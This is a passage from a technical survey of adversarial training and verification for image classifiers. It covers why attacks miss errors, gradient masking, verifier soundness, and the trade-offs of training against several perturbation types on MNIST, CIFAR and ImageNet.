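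If the loop stops, the final network is the best one that meets the requirement. It meets the requirement everywhere because the verifier found no violation. It also performs at least as well as any other network that satisfies the stored constraints, and every network that meets the full requirement satisfies those constraints.

Whether the loop stops depends on the model and the region. Boetius and colleagues' results, as of June 2023, were as follows:

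| Model | Region | Counterexample | Is the loop certain to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, linear support vector machine, deep linear network | Bounded, with flat sides | Most-violating | Yes |
| Linear classifier or single neuron | Box | Most-violating, at a corner | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | Most-violating | Open |
| Neural network | Unbounded | Most-violating | No |
| Any model in general | Any | Any | No |

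The positive results concern linear requirements. For linear models, the worst violation is always at a corner of the region. Once a corner is in the store, the model can never violate the requirement there again, so the loop ends after adding each corner at most once. This can still take very long, because a box around an MNIST image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners.

The argument about corners fails for neural networks because the worst violation can be anywhere in the region and can move whenever the weights change. Robustness to small changes in each pixel is a requirement on a bounded region, so it falls under the case that Boetius and colleagues left open.

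When the region is unbounded, the loop can move steadily away from the solution, even for small networks. In one example, max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) must be at least 1 for every real x, and the objective is to minimize max(0, −θ). The solution is θ = −1. If the loop starts at θ = 0, the verifier can return x = 0, which moves the loop to θ = 1. The verifier then returns x = 1, the loop moves to θ = 2, and this continues without end.

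### Endless improvement

Early-exit verifiers, in the last row of the table, return the first counterexample they find instead of the worst one. Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop may then never finish, even for a model with a single parameter (Proposition 4.5).

The model's output is θ − x, and the requirement is that it must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1. This means that θ must be at least 1. Performance is best when θ is close to zero, so the loop starts at θ = 0 and always chooses the smallest value that satisfies the stored constraints. That value is the largest counterexample so far. Suppose that in round N the verifier returns x = 1/2 − 1/(N + 2):

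| Round | Counterexample and new θ | Inputs that meet the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 25% |
| 3 | 3/10 | 30% |
| 4 | 1/3 | 33.3% |
| 98 | 49/100 | 49% |

Every round corrects some inputs, keeps all the earlier corrections and makes no new errors, so the model exactly meets the conditions for steady improvement. But θ never reaches 1/2, and the upper half of the inputs is never corrected.

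In the earlier example where robustness stayed below 70%, the attack could not reach the remaining errors. Here the verifier could return any of them, and it always finds a counterexample when one exists. The limit on successful attacks gives no finite bound here, because the model is a threshold on a continuous interval, and the class of such thresholds has infinite Littlestone dimension.

Either a better attack or a better learner would solve the problem. A verifier that returns the worst violation, x = 1, completes the repair in one step. Alternatively, a defender who knows that θ = 1 is sufficient could start at 1/2 and always move θ to the midpoint between the latest counterexample and 1. After nine updates, at most 1 in 1,024 inputs would remain unrepaired, whichever counterexamples the verifier returned. Under this rule, however, θ would no longer be the smallest value that satisfies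 the stored constraints, so the proof of optimality would not apply.

### Weaker searches in practice

Boetius and colleagues tested whether early-exit verifiers cause problems in practice. They repaired aircraft-control networks in 34 cases and an MNIST classifier in 50, using both an early-exit verifier and one that finds the worst violation. The worst-violation verifier usually needed fewer rounds, but each round took longer, and the early-exit verifier finished sooner in most cases. On two sets of smaller networks, the difference rarely exceeded 30 seconds.

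Ordinary attacks helped even more. In another MNIST experiment, Boetius and colleagues searched for violations with a multi-step gradient attack and used the early-exit verifier only when the attack found none. The attack was about ten times as fast as the verifier, sometimes found worse violations, and made the repair much faster overall. A defender can therefore use an imperfect attack for most rounds and still end with a proof, as long as a verifier checks the final model.

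Each MNIST repair made a small network robust around just 25 training images, against perturbations of up to 0.03 per pixel. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that requirements of this size have no practical relevance. Such a proof also applies only to the regions named in the requirement, so it does not cover new images.

They also repaired linear regression models that predict where an item is stored in a database. For these models, the loop is certain to stop if step 1 finds the best weights exactly. Each requirement has only two corners, so the defender can also impose all the constraints at once and solve the problem exactly without a loop. With the stricter of two error limits, this exact method succeeded on 72% of the models, compared with 58% and 30% for two existing programs that use the loop. The exact method finds a solution whenever one exists, so no weights can meet the requirement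 for the other 28%. But the loops also failed on many repairable models, so a proof that the ideal loop stops does not ensure that a practical version will succeed.

The guarantees differ in what they require of the attack and the learner:

| Method | Required attack | Required learner | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | The attack that real attackers use | Any | When the loop stops, adversarial risk on the training data is no higher than the training loss |
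| RAD with an approximate attack | A search with a known miss rate | Any | The same bound plus δ, with high probability |
| CycleRobust | Perfect | Online learner with finite d, and an available model that withstands every permitted change | Low worst-case risk on new inputs |
| Stopping after a long run of failed attacks | Any attack that stays the same | Online learner with finite d, and an available model that withstands this attack | Low error on new inputs under this attack only |
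| Updating after every real attack | Any, including one that changes | Online learner with finite d, and an available model that withstands every permitted change | At most d successful attacks in total |
| Counterexample-guided repair | A verifier that finds the worst violation | Exact optimisation under constraints | The best model that meets the requirement, if the loop stops |

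## Why attacks leave parts of the misclassified region unexplored

CycleRobust and counterexample-guided repair need an attack or a verifier that always finds an error when one exists. The attacks that defenders run on neural networks miss errors for several reasons. With more computing time, an attack can find some of these errors, but it would miss others however long it ran.

### One example for each image

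An attack normally returns one result for each starting image. Running an attack once on the 60,000 MNIST training images therefore adds at most 60,000 examples to the store, however many misclassified points surround each image.

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) estimated how many errors can surround a single image. For each of 500 images that Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, labelled correctly, they searched for up to 100 adversarial changes of equal size, all at right angles to one another. They found more than 50 for 30% of the images. Correcting one of these errors does not necessarily correct the rest, because the boundary between classes can move away from the image in one direction and stay where it was in the others.

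A defender can collect more examples by restarting the search or by targeting each wrong label in turn. For a digit, targeting every wrong label gives up to nine examples but takes nine times the computation.

### Small changes and thin layers

An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just inside the misclassified region M, so Nguyen and colleagues expected retraining against such attacks to take a huge number of rounds. In their drawing of a classifier's boundary before and after retraining, examples from small changes lie along the edge of M and hardly move the boundary, while examples from large changes lie deep inside M and move it a long way in each round.

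As in the interval example, the number of rounds depends more on how deep each correction goes than on how much volume it removes, because a thin layer can hold a lot of volume in high dimensions. Suppose M is a ball in 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of an MNIST image. The outermost thousandth of its radius contains 1 − 0.999⁷⁸⁴, or about 54%, of its volume. Correcting that layer would remove more than half of M, but an attacker would have to go only a thousandth of the radius further to reach the part that is still misclassified.

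### Searches that start from the data

Attacks start from images in the dataset and search within the perturbation budget ε of each one. When the budget limits Euclidean distance, the search area is a ball of radius ε. The volume of a ball grows with its radius raised to the power of the number of dimensions, so in 784 dimensions a ball of radius 0.9ε fills only

0.9⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁻³⁶

of a ball of radius ε. If retraining corrected every error within 0.9ε of an image and none beyond, it would leave almost the entire volume of permitted changes uncorrected.

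The balls around the training images also leave gaps between them. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, modelled data as a surface with few dimensions, k, inside a space with many, d. Digits, for example, vary in far fewer ways than an image has pixels. A robust classifier must be right everywhere within ε of the surface. With n training points on a surface of k-dimensional volume V, the share of this neighbourhood that lies within ε of a training point is at most

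π^(k/2) · Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1) · εᵏ · n / V

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The bound holds when ε is small enough that different parts of the neighbourhood do not overlap. For a fixed number of training points, the bound approaches zero as d grows.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested this on two flat squares, each 20 units wide and 2 units apart. They placed 450 training points so that everything on the squares was within 1 unit of a training point. With ε = 1, the formula implies that the balls around the training points cover at most 3.5% of the neighbourhood in 100 dimensions and 0.7% in 500. After adversarial training with PGD at ε = 1, attacks still easily found errors less than 1 unit from the squares, and the errors got closer as the number of dimensions increased. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) concludes that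 an attacker confined to these balls cannot generate examples throughout the region that needs protection.

The usual reply is that training on an example corrects more than a small ball around it, because each training step changes weights that affect many inputs. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on MNIST resisted most attacks on test images it had not seen in training. Measuring by volume can also overstate the danger. A network that is right everywhere within 0.9ε of every possible image may be wrong on nearly all of the volume within ε, yet it is perfectly robust against an attacker limited to 0.9ε.

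The experiment with the squares partly supports this reply. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, used the same 450 points and withstood the attacks at every distance and in every dimension tested. The balls around those points covered no more of the space than before, but the classifier extended the labels correctly into the gaps between them. The adversarially trained network only partly did this. Increasing its training set to 1,682 and then 6,498 points made the network more robust, especially with few extra dimensions, but it never matched the nearest-neighbour classifier with 450. The protection that stored examples give therefore depends on the learner as well as on the volume around the examples.

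### Rare errors close to most inputs

An error can be too rare for random testing to find and still lie close to most inputs. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random points, but a PGD search that stayed on the sphere found errors an average of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

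Gilmer and colleagues proved that this closeness does not depend on the type of model. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is now the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on a normal curve. The errors are furthest from the other points when they form a single cap on the sphere, and in high dimensions even a small cap extends almost to the equator. For 500 dimensions the formula gives these limits:

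| Share of inputs misclassified | Largest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 |

Reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000 only slightly more than doubles the distance, so retraining could remove nearly all of M and still leave an error near most inputs. The result resembles Diochnos and colleagues' result for strings of bits. It has a similar limitation because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, real data may be closer to a structured surface than to a uniform sphere.

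A network can avoid the problem by making no errors at all. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients. This network makes no errors exactly when every coefficient lies between about 0.59 and 1. With an unlimited supply of new training points, all 500 ended up in that range. With a million training points, well over half ended up outside it, so the network must misclassify some points. Random testing would almost certainly never find them, and the network again made no errors on 20 million random points.

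### Searches that get stuck

Gradient search can also miss errors within the area it is supposed to search. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how much the Carlini-Wagner attack misses by comparing it with Reluplex, an exact verifier that either proves no adversarial example exists within a given distance or returns one. They repeatedly narrowed the distance until they had found the smallest change that causes a misclassification, to within 0.001.

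They used ten MNIST images and tried to produce all nine wrong labels for each. They tested two networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially with the method of Mądry and colleagues. The table covers the cases in which Reluplex finished. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Network | Measure of change | Cases finished | Average found by attack | Average true minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
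| Ordinary | Largest change to any pixel | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Adversarially trained | Largest change to any pixel | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| Adversarially trained | Sum of changes to all pixels | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

The attack came within about 12% of the minimum on the first measure and 6% on the second. But an image matching the averages in the middle row would look safe at a budget of 0.2, even though there is an error at 0.193. In many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result.

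Carlini and colleagues traced these gaps to local minima. The search began by moving away from the nearest error and settled on a more distant one. Starting from random nearby points did not help much, but the search found the true minimum when given a small step towards it. The defender cannot take that step without already knowing where the error is.

These figures come from networks with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They also measure only the distance to the nearest error, which is weak evidence of how much of M the attack missed.

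In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to have errors that are hard to find. Each network had to misclassify ten chosen points near the edge of the perturbation budget and withstand PGD everywhere else. To make the networks withstand PGD, the training kept the changes that PGD had found for each input over the last 300 passes through the data, much as accumulated retraining keeps old examples.

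Zhou and colleagues then attacked the finished networks with AutoAttack and with 1,000 restarts of a 5,000-step PGD search. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted errors. On those 206 inputs, they would give a robust accuracy of 100%, while the true figure is zero. None of the inputs had more than 75 dimensions, so high dimension was not the main obstacle. In the two networks they examined more closely, the average distance from a planted error to a correctly classified point was under 0.001, compared with perturbation budgets of 0.5 and 0.2. The pockets of error were apparently too small for the gradient to guide the attacks to them.

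The experiment shows that a network can pass a very thorough search with a current ensemble of attacks and still have errors within the budget. Because the errors were planted, it does not measure how often ordinary training produces such pockets.

### Changes an attack is not allowed to make

Even a perfect search covers only the changes that its rules permit. If an attacker may change each MNIST pixel by up to 0.3, they can change all 784 pixels by that amount, moving the image a Euclidean distance of 8.4, but they can't turn a single black pixel white, even though that moves the image a distance of only 1.

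Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite tests of the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which was trained against attacks that limited how much each pixel could change. Its accuracy fell to 35% when the attack instead limited Euclidean distance, and to 0% when the attack limited the number of changed pixels.

They argue that we should expect such failures even if training works as intended, and give the example of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 3. The best boundary against changes of limited Euclidean length runs halfway between the spheres, 1 unit from each. In 500 dimensions, the best boundary against changes of limited size per coordinate comes within 0.12 units of the inner sphere. An attacker can cross it with a very small Euclidean change, which an attack with a tight limit on each coordinate may never try.

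The size of the changes used in training also matters. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that networks trained with a fixed ε became robust only to changes of that size, so they chose a new ε at random for each training example.

### Training that disables the attack

Sometimes retraining itself makes an attack miss errors. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on examples from a one-step attack, similar to FGSM, that pushes each image towards the class the network considers least likely. They then tested the network with one-step and iterative attacks that could change each pixel by up to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255.

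| Attack | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after training on one-step examples |
|---|---|---|
| One step, towards least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, towards least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Iterative, away from correct class | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The network was almost as accurate against the one-step attack as on unmodified images, but little or no better than before against iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples in 2016 but gained nothing from it, and suggested that a much larger network might be necessary.

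Tramèr and colleagues explained the result as gradient masking. One-step training minimises the loss on the images the attack produces. That loss can be low because the network is robust, so that no permitted change does much damage, or because the network makes the attack produce harmless images while damaging ones still exist. The training loss does not distinguish between these solutions, because the weights determine both how the network classifies an image and which images the attack produces.

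A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose an attacker may change one pixel by any δ between −0.1 and 0.1, and that this changes the loss by

10δ − 2,000δ³

At δ = 0 the slope is positive, so FGSM increases the pixel by 0.1. But the loss curve bends down again, so this step lowers the loss by 1. Decreasing the pixel by 0.1 would have raised the loss by 1. An attacker who first moves by 0.05 in a random direction and then measures the slope finds the damaging change half of the time, because the slope leads to −0.1 from −0.05 but back to 0 from 0.05.

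Tramèr and colleagues tried this kind of random first step on the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. The error rate on ImageNet rose from 26.6% to 64.8%, higher than the 58.3% under an attack that took two gradient steps. The local gradient was therefore a worse guide than a random direction. The gradients were larger on average than in the ordinary network (0.17 compared with 0.10), so a defender who checked only for vanishing gradients would not have noticed the problem.

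An MNIST network trained on examples from the improved attack was more than 90% accurate against the one-step attack with a random start, but only 18.0% accurate under 20-step PGD. Pan reported sudden collapses in 2026, which show that one-step training can still fail this way.

### Examples from other models

An image that fools one model often fools another. Tramèr and colleagues used this in ensemble adversarial training, which alternates between examples made against the current network and examples made against other networks whose weights stay fixed. Training can weaken attacks on the current network by distorting its gradients, but this distortion does not weaken the examples made against the fixed networks.

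Accumulated retraining has a similar advantage for its stored examples, because they come from earlier versions of the model that no longer change, but not for its new examples.

The next table gives error rates for Inception v3 when an attack can change each pixel by up to 16 out of 256 brightness levels. The last column gives the highest error rate from a set of attacks crafted on networks that Tramèr and colleagues had kept out of training.

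| Examples used in training | Unmodified images | One-step attack on the network itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial examples | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Its own | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Its own and those of two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Its own and those of three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

Training on adversarial examples from two other networks reduced errors under attacks transferred from networks not used in training. The worst error rate under these attacks fell from 40.8% to 34.0%, and for a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, it fell from 34.5% to 27.0%. But this ensemble training did not meaningfully improve robustness to iterative attacks that used the network's own weights.

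Adding a third fixed network barely helped against transferred attacks and made the one-step attack on the network being trained much more successful. Examples made by attacking that network had fallen from a third to a quarter of the adversarial examples in training. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the main benefit comes from separating the attack from the model being trained, and that greater variety adds little. They also proved a bound on the error under future transferred attacks, but only for attacks that are not much stronger, on average, than those used in training.

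A defence's average accuracy across attacks can be misleading. In a 2017 public competition, the winning defence averaged 95.3% accuracy across the submitted attacks, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against the most effective one. Another entry, which randomly altered images before passing them to a network produced by ensemble training, had the highest worst-case accuracy, at 53.6%.

### Errors that move

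Retraining moves the boundary, so even a complete map of M would then be out of date. This is one reason the sanitising network did much better on old Carlini-Wagner examples than on fresh ones.

Further training can create errors in a model that had none. Gilmer and colleagues set the coefficients of their simpler network to values that classified points on both spheres perfectly, then continued ordinary training. After 1,000 steps the average loss had fallen, but adversarial examples had appeared. Training had lowered the loss by making the network more confident on typical points, while making it wrong in a few directions.

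Adversarial training can also bring errors closer to some images. Carlini and colleagues compared their two MNIST networks on the 35 cases that Reluplex solved for both. Adversarial training increased the average smallest successful change from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. But in 7 of the 35 cases, the nearest error moved closer by an average of 12.8%. Since Reluplex had proved these distances, a weak attack cannot explain either result. The lemmas require improvement without such losses.

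The same comparison suggests that PGD training did not cause gradient masking here. The Carlini-Wagner attack overshot the true minimum distortion by about the same percentage on both networks. If training had hidden errors from gradient search, that percentage should have been higher on the PGD-trained network.

### New attacks as evidence

The defender learns little from a failed attack unless there is reason to think the attack would have succeeded on a vulnerable model. Published defences have often failed as soon as someone designed a better attack. Carlini and colleagues noted that new attacks had already broken seven defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, more than half of those proposed there.

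A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness if it differs from those used in training, and if its designer knows how the defence works and has a reason to break it. Similar results from very different attacks also strengthen the evidence. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues with an attack that uses no gradients. It moves each test image towards every other test image, as far as the budget allows, and checks whether the label changes. This reduced accuracy to 90.6%, close to the 88.79% that the best gradient attack had achieved by then. If masked gradients had been hiding many easy errors, the simpler attack might have found them.

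Such agreement can still be misleading, because different attacks can miss the same errors. For example, PGD and the four attacks in AutoAttack all missed the 206 planted errors.

### Exhaustive search and certificates

When few changes are permitted, a defender can check every one. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels, so there are 199,920 ways to change one pixel, and a computer can easily test them all. There are about 20 billion ways to change exactly two pixels, and testing them all takes a lot of computation for one image and is impractical for a large test set. The 3⁷⁸⁴ ways to raise, lower or leave alone each pixel are far too many to test. Exhaustive search can therefore determine whether any one-pixel change fools the model, but not whether a very faint change to the whole image does.

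A certificate proves that no permitted change to an image will make the model misclassify it, without testing the changes one at a time. Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, which attacks cannot provide. Suppose that, out of 1,000 test images, an attack succeeds on 200 and a verifier certifies 700. Robust accuracy is then between 70% and 80%. Only the remaining 100 images are unresolved, so the defender knows where to search harder.

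For a single image, *E-Globe* (2026) similarly narrows the uncertainty by calculating upper and lower bounds on how close the network comes to an error. It stops when the bounds prove the image safe, reveal a counterexample or lie within a chosen distance of each other. This avoids some of the work of exact verification, which scales poorly to large networks.

In 2017, Carlini and colleagues could verify only networks with a few hundred neurons. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on networks ranging from aircraft controllers with five inputs and 300 neurons to an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. Some tests of the ImageNet classifier allowed a change to one pixel, and others allowed changes to all 150,528 input values. The tools cannot necessarily verify every network in the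 competition within the time limit. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) still describes a large gap between the networks that verifiers can fully handle and those in practical use, except where engineers deliberately keep networks small.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that three of them had "proved" robustness for inputs with planted errors. Two of the three, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, used the same software library, which miscalculated one type of network layer. The developers fixed the bug, and α,β-CROWN won the 2026 verification competition. The organisers had already included a version of SoundnessBench in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). Every test in that version had a counterexample, so a claimed proof probably meant a bug in the verifier.

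When two tools in the 2026 competition disagreed, the one that claimed to have found an error had to supply the input that caused it. The organisers then ran that input through a fixed version of the network. Tools earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one. Ladner and colleagues warn that rounding still matters for inputs very close to the boundary, because many verifiers model networks with exact numbers, while computers run them with limited precision. A proof about the mathematical network may therefore not hold for the program a defender uses.

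## Adding new attacks without losing protection against old ones

Finding an error helps the defender only if retraining corrects it without undoing earlier corrections. Nguyen and colleagues assumed that a network with enough capacity and data can do this. Their October 2017 test did not settle the question, because adding a second attack helped on MNIST but hurt on CIFAR-10.

Later researchers tested the assumption in two settings. In joint training, the defender has every attack from the start and trains on them together, which tests whether one network can withstand them all. In sequential training, the defender adapts an existing network whenever a new attack appears, often without access to the old examples. The network may then lose protection against an earlier attack, even though it could have learned to withstand both the old attack and the new one.

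### Average loss and worst attack

In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compared two ways to train on attacks A₁, …, Aₙ together. One minimises the average loss over the attacks:

minimise over θ the average, over (x, y), of [L(θ, A₁(x), y) + … + L(θ, Aₙ(x), y)] / n

The other trains only on the attack that does the most damage to each image:

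minimise over θ the average, over (x, y), of the maximum over i of L(θ, Aᵢ(x), y)

Retraining on an accumulated set with equally many examples from each attack resembles the average-loss method. As in the four-model example, a model can have a lower average loss across attacks but a higher loss on its worst attack, which benefits an attacker who can choose among them.

Union accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every attack tested, measures protection against such an attacker.

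The attacks in these studies mostly differ in how they limit the size of a change. Besides the per-pixel and Euclidean limits, many of the studies use a total limit, which caps the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels but allows large changes to a few of them.

### A trade-off that no classifier can avoid

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data, protection against one type of change rules out protection against another. In their construction, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η is a constant divided by √d.

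For example, let p₀ = 95%, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. An attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 cannot reverse the sign of the strong feature, but one who may change the features by a total of 2 can turn it from +1 to −1.

A classifier that instead adds up the weak features gets about 300 for positive inputs and −300 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 100, so it is right 99.9% of the time. A total change of 2 barely affects this sum, but changing every feature by 0.06 moves it by 600, which makes a typical positive input look like a typical negative one.

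No cleverer classifier can escape the problem. With a limit of 2η per feature for one attack and a total limit of 2 for the other, the average of the two error rates is at least 50% for every classifier, no better than always answering +1. A short argument shows why:

1. Take the positive inputs and lower every weak feature by 2η. The strong feature still points to +1, but the weak ones now point to −1.
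2. Take the negative inputs and reverse the sign of the strong feature, a total change of 2. Again the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1.
3. These two groups of attacked inputs have exactly the same distribution but opposite labels. If a classifier is right on 70% of one group, it is wrong on 70% of the other.
4. The same holds with positive and negative exchanged, so the errors under the two attacks average at least 50%.

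Nguyen and colleagues judge errors against the correct label of the changed input. By that standard these inputs have no clear label, so the theorem does not contradict their lemmas. But accumulated retraining gives each stored example the label of the input it came from. In this case, the store would fill with two kinds of example that look alike but have opposite labels. A large network could memorise them, but no amount of capacity or data would let it classify new ones correctly.

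Tramèr and Boneh also proved that robustness to changes with a per-feature limit is nearly incompatible with robustness to small rotations and shifts. The theorem shows that a trade-off can be unavoidable, but they caution that their data are much simpler than real images, so the result may not hold for photographs.

### Joint training on images

On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on one type of limit or on all three:

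| Limits used in training | Accuracy, per-pixel | Accuracy, total | Accuracy, Euclidean | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-pixel | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| Total | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| Euclidean | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three, average loss | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| All three, worst attack | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

Adding attacks raised union accuracy, the accuracy against an attacker who can choose among the three, from 6.8% to about 50%, but reduced the network's protection against per-pixel changes by up to 19 points. Without any trade-off, a single network could match each specialist and reach a union accuracy of 71.8%. Gradient masking accounts for part of the shortfall.

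These figures come from fresh attacks on each trained network. The attacks included gradient-free searches that training had not used, but all of them used the same three types of limit as training.

On CIFAR-10, joint training on attacks with per-pixel and total limits gave a union accuracy of 61.1%, compared with the 66.2% that would be possible without a trade-off. The networks had enough capacity to fit the training examples, since they reached 100% accuracy on them. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised more because they could not learn features that resist both attacks.

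They also tested mixtures of attacks that training had not included, such as rotating an image by part of the permitted angle and then adding noise with the rest of the budget. For networks trained on both per-pixel noise and rotations with shifts, these mixtures lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing per-pixel and total changes on CIFAR-10 lowered it only from 61.1% to 58.0%. A network that withstands two attacks separately can therefore still fail when an attacker combines weaker versions of both.

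### Combining the limits inside each step

Worst-attack training runs a separate search for each limit and compares the results at the end. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, made the comparison after every step instead. Their method, multi steepest descent, works as follows:

1. From the current change, take one step suited to each type of limit, and bring each result back within its own limit.
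2. Keep whichever result gives the highest loss.
3. Repeat from there.

The search can start with small changes to every pixel and switch to large changes in a few pixels if those are more damaging. Separate searches cannot build on each other's progress.

In tests by Maini and colleagues, their method achieved a union accuracy of 58.4% on MNIST, compared with 42.1% for worst-attack training and 34.9% for average-loss training. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 47.0%, 34.9% and 40.6%, so average-loss training did better than worst-attack training there. The two simpler methods were also hard to tune. On MNIST, worst-attack training exceeded 40% in only a tenth of the configurations tried, whereas their own method exceeded 50% in about 40% of them. They used many methods to generate new attacks on each trained network, but their main results cover only the three types of perturbation limit used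 in training.

Multi steepest descent's advantage over worst-attack training on CIFAR-10 later disappeared. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) lists results from repeated training runs, with the finished networks tested using AutoAttack. Multi steepest descent averaged 43.9% and worst-attack training 44.0%. The paper's own method reached 44.6%, but that lead was no larger than the variation between runs, which was 0.6 to 0.8 points.

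RAMP aims to soften the trade-off between attacks. Jiang and Singh noticed that when they took a network robust to per-pixel changes and trained it further on total-limit examples, a single pass through the data destroyed much of the old protection. Their method has three parts:

- It trains on only two of the three limits, choosing those for which even a specialised network has the lowest accuracy under its own attack. With the usual budgets, these are the per-pixel and total limits.
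- It generates an example of each type for every image and trains on the more damaging one. Where the network is right under the first attack, a penalty pushes its output under the second attack towards the same probabilities.
- It compares the weight changes that ordinary and adversarial training would make, layer by layer, and mixes in the ordinary ones where the two point in similar directions.

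The gains were clearer on some larger networks. Compared with a method that picks one of the two attacks at random, RAMP raised union accuracy from 51.2% to 53.5% on the largest CIFAR-10 network and from 26.7% to 29.7% on an ImageNet network. Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.0% to 64.9%. When Jiang and Singh tripled the Euclidean budget, RAMP reached 37.3% and the random method, which never trains on Euclidean changes, reached 25.5%, but RAMP's clean accuracy was almost 10 points lower. RAMP therefore protects better against an attacker who can choose between attacks, but partly by lowering accuracy on ordinary images.

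*S2O* (2026) adds a term based on weight statistics to RAMP and reports the best union accuracy yet for two sets of budgets. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) spreads the protection over more than one set of weights. It trains one network against per-pixel changes and another against total changes, then finds a curved path between their weights along which the loss stays low. Networks at different points on the path have different strengths. Some of their layers become "experts", and a small router picks one for each input.

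This improved union accuracy by 2.37 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 on ImageNet-100 over the better of two earlier methods, one of them multi steepest descent. The tests again used the limits from training. An attacker can try to steer an input towards an expert that handles it badly, so Zhang and Wang exclude specialists that are too weak against other attacks. The trade-off theorem applies to any classifier, including one with a router. Separate experts can therefore only recover what a single set of weights loses through limited capacity or imperfect training.

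*Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" for the average of the accuracies under two limits, so its union figures are not comparable with these. The MNIST network trained only on per-pixel changes would average 51.2% under the per-pixel and Euclidean limits, but an attacker who could choose between them would succeed on at least 88.7% of images.

### Forgetting when attacks arrive in sequence

Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, trained networks on one attack and then continued on another alone. On CIFAR-10, the order made a large difference. The table also includes their replay method, AIR:

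| Training | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, then PGD | 34.90% | 35.21% |
| PGD, then FGSM | 60.24% | 17.14% |
| FGSM, then PGD, with AIR | 53.39% | 44.12% |
| PGD, then FGSM, with AIR | 52.26% | 43.00% |
| Both together | 49.81% | 42.56% |

On MNIST, a network trained against PGD and then FGSM ended with 2.56% accuracy under PGD. A network trained in the opposite order kept 96.48% accuracy under FGSM and reached 94.71% under PGD.

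FGSM and PGD search the same set of permitted changes, so any network that withstands all of those changes withstands both attacks. The trade-off theorem therefore cannot explain the losses. A lack of capacity cannot explain them either, because the network trained on both attacks together had far higher PGD accuracy than the one that learned FGSM last.

Zhou and Hua suggest that a network adapting to an easy attack is more likely to overfit, which would explain why switching from PGD to FGSM does more damage. But training on FGSM alone can also cause gradient masking, even in a network that was never trained on another attack. Some of the apparent forgetting may therefore be the usual weakness of one-step training. A network trained only on FGSM would have been a useful control.

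AIR, short for anisotropic and isotropic replay, does not store old examples. It keeps a frozen copy of the old network as a teacher and imitates replay with the new attack's examples:

1. Train on examples of the new attack as usual.
2. Make disturbed copies of these examples by adding random noise and then rotating, cropping, flipping or partly erasing them. Also blend random pairs of examples.
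3. Penalise the new network wherever its output on the copies and blends differs from the teacher's.
4. Penalise differences between the new network's outputs on an example and on its disturbed copy.

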